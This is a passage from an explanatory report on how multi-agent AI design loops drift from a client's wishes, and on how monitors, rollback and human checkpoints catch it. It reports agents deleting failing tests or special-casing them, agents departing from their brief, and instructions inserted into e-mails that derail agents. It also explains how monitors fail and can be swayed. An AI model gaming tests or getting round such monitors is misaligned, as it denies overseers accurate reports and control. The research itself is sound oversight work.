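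Some of the agents' decisions departed from the aim of building a browser from scratch. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer, describes how the agents imported an existing library to lay out pages and switched off JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, while their own engine for it was unfinished. During a run, Lin could stop the agents but not redirect them. He attributes the imported libraries to the brief, which did not specify which parts the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

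The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It sells the tool that produced these scores, and it did not test how well the browser displays pages. Code this hard to maintain would be drift if the designer wanted a browser to maintain for years, but it was not necessarily drift here, because Cursor wanted an experiment.

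By July, Cursor had redesigned its system. Lin acknowledges in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software", and compares the old and new systems on another task, recreating SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor graded the results with tests that the agents didn't know about. With four different combinations of models, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests after four hours, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

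In one combination, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old system's program had 64,305 lines and the new one's had 9,908. The test results didn't reflect this difference, although anyone who had to maintain the program would much prefer the shorter one. The rate of changes was also a poor measure of quality. With another model, the old system recorded 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, and built three separate packages for the same query language.

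Cursor's redesign changed several things at once, so it's unclear which changes helped. Planners had to make sure that no two groups of agents settled the same question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer, and Lin suspects these reviewers made a major difference.

### Giving agents different information on purpose

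Cursor's reviewers differed mainly in what they could see. Some read everything the worker had written while doing the task, some saw only the result, and some saw only the program as a whole. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) builds a writing system around such differences. One agent drafts a document from a set of sources. A fact-checker compares the draft with the sources and blocks any claim they don't support. A critic then judges, without seeing the sources, whether the draft is clear and fulfils the task. A critic who had seen good evidence in the sources might overlook the draft's failure to present it. The critic has no function for opening the source files, so the separation doesn't depend on it following instructions.

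Waites used the system on 474 small writing tasks. In one, the user asked for a literature review, but the only source was a list of search results. The first draft contained invented themes, and the fact-checker blocked it. A later draft that only listed the papers passed the fact-checker, but the critic gave it 28 out of 100. In the next draft, the system declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the score rose to 85. Both checks were needed because the critic couldn't have recognised the invented themes and the fact-checker accepted the bare list. The fifth draft presented the refusal as a success of the system's design and scored 92, which suggests that the critic's scores partly reflected its own preferences.

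The totals are less informative. The fact-checker rejected 52% of the documents it examined, and Waites takes the near-even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but rejecting documents at random could produce the same split. Scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts, but much of that rise was built in because the system kept revising until a draft scored at least 85. The study didn't include a comparison with a critic that could see everything, all the agents came from one family of models, and a person supervised throughout. Waites accepts that the results justify a controlled experiment but don't replace one.

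Song's experiment provides a partial comparison, with weak results. On a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. When other models did the reviewing, hiding the original request raised the score by two or three points for the two Gemini models and barely changed it for GPT-5.4. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment gives a better reason to keep the agents' conversation histories separate, since the judge's scores were most inflated when judge and author had read the same conversation.

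A separate context may not be enough if the critic has to solve the whole problem again, because it can make new mistakes. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of agents for complex work, gives each checker one claim, the evidence for it and the relevant requirement. The checker tries to disprove the claim, for example by looking for a counterexample or checking a date. This narrow task is closer to a measurement than to a general review, and it leaves the checker less room to propose improvements.

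What to hide from a critic depends on which faults it is meant to find. A critic that never sees the librarian's brief can notice that the cancel button doesn't work, but it can't know that nobody asked for user accounts. So at least one critic needs the original four-sentence brief, ideally without the planner's expanded version or the generator's reasons for its additions. Another could receive only the finished page and the task of booking the room for Thursday evening, because most visitors will have nothing else.

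## How drift can be detected and corrected automatically

Critics propose changes, so even good critics keep the design changing. A monitor is a program or model that only checks whether something has gone wrong in the loop, so that another part of the system can undo the damage or advise the agents. The monitor can't observe the designer's valuation $U$ during the run, so it has to compare things it can observe.

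### What a monitor can compare

| Comparison | On the library's page | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact with fixed acceptance tests | A script books the room, cancels the booking, reads the type size and times the page on an old phone | Any wish that nobody turned into a test |
| Each version with the one before | A script measures the size of the edit, or a model judges which version is better | A slow decline, and faults that both versions share |
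| The agents' actions with the original brief | A program checks whether adding a photo gallery has anything to do with the librarian's four sentences | Unwanted work that looks relevant, and necessary work that the agents never did |

Acceptance tests are the most dependable of these, because agents cannot change the result by arguing. In the invented case of the security and accessibility critics, whose requests raised the loading time from 1.6 to 3.5 seconds, a three-second limit would have rejected the last request automatically. A log of the measurements would have shown the problem earlier, since the loading time rose by about half a second per round while the page was still passing. The agents must not be able to edit the tests, because agents sometimes delete a failing test or write special code to satisfy it. Even then, a page could pass every test and look like a software firm's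 website.

The size of each edit is easy to measure, but small edits show only that the critique loop has converged, not that the resulting design meets the designer's objective.

A model that judges which of two versions is better can do more, but it may miss a slow decline. Suppose the librarian's valuation falls by half a point per round, from 8 to 5 over six rounds, and the model detects only differences of a full point or more. It will never detect the decline if it compares each version with the one before, but it will after two rounds if it compares each version with the first draft.

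*AgentTether* (2026) compares actions with the brief by turning the goal and each proposed action into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measuring the distance between them. The limit on this distance is strictest for destructive actions and loosest for gathering information, and a language model confirms the high-risk cases. This works best when an agent moves to a different subject. Becker and colleagues tried a similar measure on their debates and found almost no relationship between a fall in similarity to the task and a fall in correctness (a correlation of 0.024, where 0 means none). A login screen has a lot in common with a booking page, so comparing embeddings would probably not flag it.

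A monitor that watches only actions also misses drift through inaction, which the overview *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes as more common than drift through wrong actions. The monitor needs a current list of requirements, such as the one STATEFORGE keeps, or it will enforce ones that the librarian has withdrawn.

### A judge that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm

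Becker and colleagues built DRIFTJudge, a language model, to detect drift without access to the right answer. It reads the task, the group's previous answer and its current answer, and judges whether the group has got worse. They tested it on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where they could check its judgments against the known answers.

The detector raised no alarm in 92% of comparisons without drift (specificity 0.92) and caught 57% of the cases with drift (recall 0.57). But 85% of its alarms were false (precision 0.15).

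These figures are compatible because drift was rare. If $b$ is the share of comparisons with drift, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times b}{\text{recall} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - b)}$$

Putting in the three reported figures gives a $b$ of about 0.024. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 14 | 10 | 24 |
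| No drift | 78 | 898 | 976 |

The estimate of 24 is close to the rate in the debates themselves, which was about 23 per 1,000 pairs of neighbouring answers. Seven-turn debates on these questions each got worse at an average of 0.14 turns, and each has six such pairs.

DRIFTJudge is right in 912 of the 1,000 comparisons, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 976. If DRIFTJudge's errors are independent, a debate with no drift has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over six comparisons. An earlier version of the paper gives a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.11, which would make the alarms slightly less trustworthy.

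The same judge's alarms would be correct much more often in a loop that drifted often. If one revision in four made the page worse, the same recall and specificity would produce about 143 correct alarms and 60 false ones per 1,000 comparisons, a precision of 70%. But those rates come from exam questions and may not hold for design. The judge's prompt includes creativity, depth and level of detail among its criteria. On the library's page, those criteria could make the judge prefer the version with more features, so it might miss the drift that the librarian cares about.

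### What happens after an alarm

Becker and colleagues tried two ways to correct drift. Regeneration discards the turn that made the answer worse and generates it once more. DRIFTPolicy adds a fourth agent, which gives the group advice based on a list of common errors, such as going off topic or making insignificant changes.

The repairs were first tested separately from the judge, using the known answers to trigger them. Out of 373 debates with Llama 3.1 70B, an average of 49.0 drifted without any repair. DRIFTPolicy lowered that average by 19%, to 39.7, and regeneration lowered it by 27%, to 35.7. These results assume a perfect detector, which a real design loop would not have.

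The paper's headline figure for DRIFTPolicy is higher, at 31%. Its conclusion links this figure to weaker agents, but the calculation in the earlier version uses the same Llama 3.1 70B. In that version, the number of debates that drifted and never recovered fell from 36 to 25, or by 30.6%. The figure of 49.0 appears to include debates that drifted but later recovered, which would explain the difference. The repairs also ranked differently in the earlier version, where advice did slightly better than regeneration, which left about 28 debates unrecovered.

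The results were much less consistent when DRIFTJudge triggered the repairs. This table shows the change in accuracy between the first and seventh turns, in percentage points.

| Model and method of deciding | No monitor | DRIFTJudge with advice | DRIFTJudge with regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, voting | −4.7 | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, consensus | −2.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, voting | −3.7 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
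| Qwen2 7B, consensus | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

The paper's own summary gives −0.08 for Qwen2 with voting and advice, but the accuracies it reports, 40.21% and 39.41%, give −0.80.

Every group still lost accuracy. Advice reduced the loss when the agents voted, but not when they edited a shared draft, which is closer to a design loop. Regeneration helped in only one of the four cases. Even these differences may be partly due to chance, because the three setups being compared already differed in accuracy by up to 4.3 points after the first turn, before DRIFTJudge had two answers to compare.

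False alarms can do harm as well as waste time. The advice agent's prompt begins with the statement that the discussion "is going badly", which would be untrue for 78 of the 92 alarms above. The agents might then change a correct answer.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when intervening is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without help, $r$ the share of those that an intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening helps when the rescues outnumber the losses:

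$$pr > (1-p)d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

For DRIFTJudge's alarms, the condition is $14r > 78d$, so the repair has to rescue drifting debates at least 5.6 times as often as it spoils healthy ones. If it rescued 30% of the drifting debates, it could spoil at most about 5% of the healthy ones.

In the same study, even a perfect predictor of failure would have raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can itself do harm. Where interruptions spoil more runs than they rescue, the study recommends letting agents finish and choosing among the results. A design loop can do this with little extra work by saving every version, although someone still has to choose the best one.

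### Separating the alarm from the advice

One way to reduce false alarms is to avoid asking the same model to both find a problem and solve it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that a model asked for corrective advice has an incentive to find something to correct. In one example, an adviser reviewed a programming agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent had the faulty code in view, but the adviser concluded that the agent hadn't found the fault and told it to keep looking. By the time the adviser suggested a repair, the agent had decided to stop.

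The LivePlan system uses fixed rules to detect when a bug-fixing agent may be going wrong. The agent's instructions are to find the bug, reproduce it, repair it and check the repair. A program labels each step with one of these phases and looks for ten warning signs. If the agent tries to submit a repair without checking it, the program blocks the action. If the agent spends more than seven steps in a row on one phase, the program lets it continue but adds advice, because a hard bug may need that long. A language model writes the advice, but only after a rule has detected a warning sign.

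Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on real software bugs with three agents, using automatic tests to check the repairs. The table shows the three agents' combined results on the harder of two benchmarks.

| Method | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |
| Adviser every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan's rules with standard messages only | 68 | 44 |
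| New plan after a complete run | 63 | 60 |

The regular adviser rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan but spoiled four times as many. Some changes in both directions are due to chance, because agents don't behave identically on every run, but chance should affect all the methods. Total success rates rose from 21.8% to 34.1%, from 13.2% to 28.4%, and from 52.5% to 58.0%. Part of this gain must come from the adviser being a stronger model than the agent it advised, but that can't explain LivePlan's advantage over the regular adviser, which used the same models.

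LivePlan consulted the adviser at least once in 83% to 94% of runs, but it did so less often within each run, about 1.5 times instead of 7.4 with one of the agents. In nearly all the runs it spoiled, the adviser gave correct advice that the agent failed to follow. In one of these runs, the agent made a correct change on the adviser's recommendation and later reversed it.

The rules check how an agent works but not whether the result meets anyone's needs. In a design loop, similar rules could detect a generator that declares the page finished without running the acceptance tests, or one that spends seven rounds on photographs while the cancel button is broken. They would not detect an unwanted login screen if the generator planned, built and tested it in the proper order.

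### Training a monitor on final results

Shen and colleagues took a different approach in October 2026. Their steering agent is a language model that learns when and how to intervene from the effect on the final result. It supervised a team with five roles: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Whenever one of them handed over its work, the steering agent went through these steps:

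1. It read the question, the earlier handovers and the message waiting for delivery.
2. It estimated whether intervening at this point would make much difference to the final answer. It did not write out any reasoning. The system simply compared the model's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" to obtain a priority between 0 and 1.
3. If the priority was low compared with a chosen threshold, the message usually went through unchanged.
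4. Otherwise the model reasoned about the problem, then either attached a note for the recipients or returned the work to the sender with feedback.

This division saves a lot of time. In tests with a single search agent, the yes/no estimate took about 0.3 seconds, while a reasoned intervention took about 30 seconds.

For training, the researchers took a point in a recorded run and had the steering agent try four interventions there. They continued the run twice after each intervention and twice without one, and scored each final answer by how many words it shared with a known correct answer. The importance of the point was the average size of the change:

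$$q = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} |R_j - b|$$

Here $R_j$ is the average score after intervention $j$, and $b$ is the average score without intervention. Suppose the run scores 0.4 without intervention, and the four interventions give scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The absolute changes are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so $q$ is 0.2. The fast estimate learns to rank points with a high $q$ above those with a low $q$.

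The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a point where intervening would do harm also counts as important. The reasoned step therefore has to learn which interventions help. Training compares each intervention's outcome with the average of all five, 0.48 in this example, and makes the first two interventions more likely and the last two less likely.

| Supervision | Average score out of 100 | Agent turns per question |
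|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, at every handover | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handover | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The steering agent raised the score by up to 5.34 points with training, but without it the agent lowered the score by 1.04 points when it intervened less often and by 7.14 points when it intervened at every handover. This is a strong reason not to simply tell a capable model to supervise the others, although the model here was small, with eight billion parameters.

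The average gain also includes some losses. When the trained agent intervened at every handover, scores rose on all four sets of questions that required several steps, in one case from 38.8 to 56.9. Scores fell by about three points on two of the three sets whose questions needed only one piece of information. A team that already does simple work well may be better off without supervision.

Shen and colleagues measured answers rather than drift itself. The steering agent ran on a newer and stronger model than the team did, and in the single-agent version its instructions included suggesting exact search queries where useful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better searching.

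### What could replace the right answer

A booking page has no reference answer whose words can be compared with it, so this training method needs a different reward. The librarian could not supply that reward by hand, because training can require too many scores. The search experiment could have used about 1.15 million scored results, with up to 60 completed continuations per question, 64 questions per training step and 300 steps.

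A model could score the pages instead, but the steering agent would then learn to raise the critic's score $S$, even where that score is wrong. Scores from a model trained on the librarian's choices between pairs of pages would be closer to $U$. They would still be unreliable for pages unlike those the librarian had compared, such as a booking page built as a 3D room.

Acceptance tests could provide part of the reward without this problem. Researchers could write complete requirements for many practice projects, give the agents only a short brief, and score the finished pages on all the requirements. The steering agent would then earn a reward for protecting wishes that the brief left out, such as a visible phone number. The tests would still not measure taste, and what the agent learns from invented clients might not suit real ones. But a team might not need to train a new steering agent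 for every generator, since the steering agent improved the results of three search models it had not trained with by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

### Finding where the drift began

Advice affects only what the agents do next, so if the page has already drifted, the system also has to decide how far back to go. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that work with applications such as e-mail and payments.

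A separate detector first flags the step where drift may have begun. A small language model then works backwards from there and decides whether each step served the original task. When a step didn't, the model lists what the agent read and changed. If the agent changed anything, the model checks the application's documentation to see whether the change can be undone. The model stops after it finds several steps in a row that served the task.

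If the drifted steps only read data, the system returns the agent's conversation to a point before the drift and lets the agent continue from there. If any step changed something outside the conversation, the system calls a person and supplies a report, because resetting the conversation won't restore a deleted message or reverse a payment. For now it does this even when the change is reversible, and the researchers leave automatic repair of such changes to future work.

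The method was tested on 40 tasks by inserting an instruction to do something else. With GPT-4o as the main agent, completion was 35.3% without the inserted instruction and 0% with it. The recovery method, which uses a small, specially trained model, raised completion to 27.5%, about three tasks short of the undisturbed result. When the same small model was used without the special training, completion stayed at 0%.

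Rolling back is not enough if the cause of the drift remains, for example in an e-mail that the agent will read again, so in that case the system adds a warning. With GPT-4o as the main agent, the completion rate recovered to 35.0%, compared with 42.5% in undisturbed runs. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, it recovered to only 7.5%, compared with 20.0%, because the agent often failed to use the warning.

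In these tests, drifting agents only read data, so the tests did not show whether the system calls a person at the right time. The inserted instructions also caused a sudden switch to a different task, which is easier to locate than the gradual drift of a page that gains one plausible feature per round. The method also assumes that every step after the drift began is off task, which is rarely true in design work.

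Design loops need a different rule for changes, since every revision changes the artefact. If the loop saves each version, changes to a draft are easy to reverse, and only actions such as e-mailing the library's members or cancelling real bookings need a person's approval. Saved versions also make some faults easy to trace. If the first draft passes the cancellation test and the twelfth revision fails it, repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range takes at most four tests to find a revision where the failure began.

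Restoring the last good version can discard later improvements. If the fourth revision lost the cancel function and the eighth fixed the calendar, going back to the third restores the cancel function but loses the calendar fix. It may be better to copy the cancel function back into the current page and run all the tests again. The cause of the drift also needs to be fixed, because if "user accounts" stays in the specification, the generator will probably rebuild the login screen after any rollback.

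### When the monitor shares the agents' errors

A monitor is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agents. DRIFTJudge ran on the agents' model, and on a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained as a critic in the earlier paper. In the debate about Jan's dusting, two agents accepted "fan" because the rewritten sentence was true. A judge using the same model might accept it for the same reason.

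Suppose the agents damage the page in 10% of rounds, and the monitor misses 20% of faults in a general test. If the agents' faults are typical, damage goes undetected in 2% of rounds. But if the monitor misses 80% of the faults these agents tend to make, damage goes undetected in 8%. A team should therefore test a monitor on mistakes its own agents have made, because planted errors may be easier to spot. DRIFTJudge's recall of 0.57 is useful because Becker and colleagues measured it on real errors from the debates.

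The text a monitor reads can also mislead it. El Hamraoui and colleagues require that whatever pushed the main agent off task not influence the recovery system. In a design loop, a persuasive explanation from the generator could sway the monitor, so it is safer to withhold such explanations from the monitor as well as from the critics.

A monitor may share fewer of the agents' errors if it uses a different model, or a script where a script is enough. On questions of taste, an automatic monitor can at best help decide when to ask the librarian.

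## Where human checkpoints help and what they should show

A checkpoint is a planned point where work stops until a person or a fixed test approves it. Tests can run after every round, but the librarian's time is limited, so work should stop for the librarian only when there is a question that the agents and tests can't settle.

Human checkpoints help most clearly when people have wishes they haven't stated. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Some participants also changed their requests after seeing results, for instance by adding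 dishes to a food order once they saw the menu.

A person also has to settle trade-offs between requirements. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people check agents' work. The agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to say whether this was an error, because the answer depends on what the traveller cares about. Similarly, only the librarian can decide whether a read-aloud player is worth a slower page. A person also needs to decide whether to accept unrequested changes, such as the museum website's 3D gallery.

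### Four places to stop

| Checkpoint | What the librarian decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the expanded brief | Whether to keep each addition, such as user accounts | Wishes that the librarian recognises only on seeing a page |
| Reviewing an early draft | Whether the page works on an old phone and suits the library | Damage in later rounds |
| Approving any change to a requirement | Whether smaller type is a fair price for showing a whole week | Changes that no agent reports |
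| Choosing among saved versions at the end | Which version to publish | Faults that every version shares |

Approving the expanded brief is the checkpoint that takes the least effort, because deleting "user accounts" from a specification takes seconds, while removing a login system from a finished page takes much longer. The planner should mark its additions so that the librarian doesn't have to hunt for them.

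Approving a plan can't cover choices that come up later. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and engineers who used coding agents said that written plans did not fully specify the choices agents made while carrying them out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then supervised the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that taking part in the planning did not help these people trust the agent to the right degree.

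Seeing an early draft can help people express preferences that a list of features does not bring out. The draft has to be a working page, because a screenshot doesn't show how slowly the page loads.

If the librarian has to approve changes to the requirements, the working brief can't drift from the original without the librarian's knowledge. A program can compare the list of requirements after each round and show the librarian any line that has changed or disappeared. If the generator shrinks the type without changing the list, only a test or a person looking at the page will catch it.

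If the designer chooses at the end, they can pick a version from a middle round, which Anthropic's engineer regularly preferred. By then, though, the agents have used all their rounds, and a flaw from the first draft may be in every version. Hiding the critic's scores until the librarian has chosen would keep them from influencing the choice.

### How often to look

A simple model shows how to space reviews during the loop. Suppose that each round has a probability $p$ of introducing a fault, that each later round built on the fault costs $r$ minutes to redo, and that a review costs $h$ minutes. If the librarian reviews the page every $n$ rounds, an average of $(n-1)/2$ rounds will follow a fault before the next review. The expected cost per round is

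$$\frac{h}{n} + \frac{pr(n-1)}{2}$$

The first part falls as reviews become rarer, and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when $n$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{pr}}$$

With invented values of $p = 0.1$, $r = 10$ and $h = 18$, the best interval is $\sqrt{36}$, or 6 rounds.

| Rounds between reviews | Reviewing, minutes per round | Redoing work, minutes per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
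| 1 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 11.5 | 12.25 |

Reviewing every round takes more than three times as much time per round as reviewing every six rounds. Halving or doubling the six-round interval adds only 1.5 minutes per round, so a rough estimate of $p$ is good enough.

The model assumes that faults are equally likely in every round and that a review takes 18 minutes however much has changed. It treats a minute of the agents' time as equal to a minute of the librarian's. If the agents' time matters less, for example because they can redo the work overnight, $r$ should be lower and the reviews further apart. The model also counts some rework twice when a batch of rounds contains two faults. Above all, it assumes that every review catches every fault.

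Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model of the same trade-off and tested its schedule of checks with 48 people. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, and participants had to find and correct its errors. Scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a check only at the end to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, tasks took 4.5% longer with the extra checks.

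This supports reviewing an early draft, but six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The outputs were also clearly right or wrong, unlike most design decisions. The experiment compared only one schedule with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that the calculated interval was the best.

The experiment also found that each check took 38% less time when people only had to consider the latest steps, so $h$ depends on the interval, contrary to the simple model's assumption. If part of the review time is fixed and the rest grows with each new round, only the fixed part belongs in the square root, because the growing part adds the same time per round at any interval. If 8 of the 18 minutes are fixed, the best interval drops from six rounds to four.

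### When the reviewer misses the fault

People often miss faults when nothing draws attention to them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

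Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. The rise could be due to that feedback or to practice.

The interval model can include missed faults. If each review catches a given fault with probability $c$, a fault survives an average of $(1-c)/c$ extra reviews, and each one adds $n$ rounds of work to redo. The best interval becomes

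$$\sqrt{\frac{2hc}{pr(2-c)}}$$

| Length of review | Share of faults caught | Best interval | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 100% | 6 rounds | 5.5 minutes |
| 18 minutes | 40% | 3 rounds | 11.5 minutes |
| 36 minutes | 80% | 7 rounds | 9.9 minutes |

If the librarian's catch rate is close to the one Dissanayake and colleagues measured, the librarian should check twice as often, and even then the cost per round doubles. A longer review is the better choice if doubling its length doubles the share of faults it catches, but whether it would is uncertain. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but the 10.8 minutes include the repair.

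The second formula also assumes that each review is a fresh chance to notice the fault. A librarian who always tests the page by booking a room will never discover that cancelling is broken, however many reviews there are. Changing the test each time would help more than adding reviews.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a designer who has just approved several good versions may examine the next one less closely.

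That can turn into rubber-stamping, where people approve work without judging it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes detecting this by watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and by planting known errors, such as showing the librarian a version with no cancel button. Approving more is not by itself a bad sign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on real use, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

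*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, perhaps because the second was better at indicating which results were doubtful.

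There is little evidence on whether people can spot drift itself. The experiments by Zhou, Dissanayake and their colleagues used short tasks with planted errors, and nobody followed one design over many rounds as it slowly moved away from what they wanted. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) is closer to real design work, with nine software features built in seven projects under a system of approvals. It had no comparison without the approvals, so it can't show what they prevented. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), Ge, Feng and colleagues surveyed 355 papers and found that requirements work made up the smallest share and that evidence from sustained use was limited.

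### What a checkpoint should show

Showing reviewers a clear record of what the agents did helps them understand the process. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people recalled 94% of an agent's major steps after seeing them as a diagram, compared with 78% after reading a chat log.

People can understand an agent's process and still misjudge its result. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people finished answers accompanied by different summaries. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had looked reasonable.

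A third study, with 12 new participants, tested an improved version of the list against the ordinary record. Accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the list and 73% without it. People correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the list, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the list, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The list's tick marks may have contributed to this false confidence, because the list showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the record was wrong. A checkpoint should therefore show measurements wherever it can. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students made 1,080 judgements about whether an update to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. Adding test results to the list of changes reduced both wrongful approvals and needless rollbacks.

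For the library, a request to change a requirement might look like this:

For example, a checkpoint could show the designer a proposal to fit a whole week on one screen, next to the designer's original instruction, "Use large type." It should state that the type would shrink from 20 points to 14, and that the proposal assumes visitors want to compare several days at once. It should also include the day's test results, which show that the page loads in 2.6 seconds on an old phone and that booking and cancelling both work. The designer can then keep the large type, accept the smaller type, or suggest something else.

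Showing the assumption lets the librarian dispute it, for example if most visitors already know which evening they want. The open-ended option also matters because some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent only let them accept or reject.

### A design team that worked without people

Unlike the request above, a long discussion between agents doesn't fit on one screen. Yang, Dudley and Kristensson (2025) ran into this problem at the University of Cambridge in *Design Activity Simulation*. A person typed in a design problem, and AI agents worked on it without help in seven roles: user, user researcher, business analyst, ethics adviser, interaction designer, developer and product manager. Most of them talked in pairs. The system summarised each discussion for the next agents, and at the end the product manager wrote a requirements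 document.

The first version produced many options but rarely evaluated them, so it focused on secondary requirements and overlooked the main goals. The researchers added a turn to evaluate ideas and put established design methods into the prompts. A jury of five researchers in human-computer interaction scored both versions out of ten. Three gave the new version at least half a point more, and two saw almost no difference.

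Seven professionals, including designers, consultants and a business owner, reviewed the agents' plans for an app to help overweight people adopt a healthy lifestyle. Their ratings averaged 8.4 out of 10 for feasibility and 5.4 for novelty. A strategy consultant found the ideas familiar but pointed out that most real projects also avoid risk. Feasible but familiar ideas would suit a village library better than a company looking for a new kind of product.

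A run took less than half an hour and produced 20,000 to 25,000 words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 80 to 100 minutes. Yang and colleagues therefore added a project assistant, a chatbot that finds relevant passages and answers questions about them. The professionals used it to look up details, summarise discussions and trace a proposed feature back to the user need behind it. They also wanted exact sources for figures, and charts or storyboards in place of some of the text.

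Some of the professionals compared the requirements document, the original discussions and the assistant's answers. When all three were consistent, these professionals were willing to trust sections on subjects they didn't know. This comparison is useful for checking that the summary is faithful, but it is weak evidence that the design is right, because all three sources come from the same discussions. If the agents invented a need for user accounts early on, a login requirement could appear in all three.

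All seven professionals wanted more control over the discussions. Two suggested stopping at the end of each stage so that a person could comment on the interim results and decide, for example, whether the app needed voice input for recording meals. One of them thought the agents' goals might not match the person's, and that a mismatch at an early stage could have a larger effect on the final result. Yang and colleagues didn't test any such stops, so the case for them rests on the professionals' informed opinion.

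### Keeping the designer in every round

The opposite arrangement lets agents criticise but leaves every change to a person. In *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for Figma, a program for designing interfaces. Three AI critics examine a design from the viewpoints of user experience, product goals and engineering. A coordinator groups their comments and puts the most serious first. The designer can question a critic, preview a suggested fix, and then apply or ignore it.

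The coordinator leaves disagreements between critics for the designer to settle. If the product critic wants a button in the brand colour and the user-experience critic finds it hard to read, the tool shows the designer the conflict. In the invented case of the slow library page, the tool could have shown the librarian that each new security or accessibility feature made the page load more slowly.

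Chen and colleagues tested the tool on prepared designs, each with about 16 planted problems, in two studies of 24 professional designers. Three experts rated the resulting designs without knowing which tool had produced each one.

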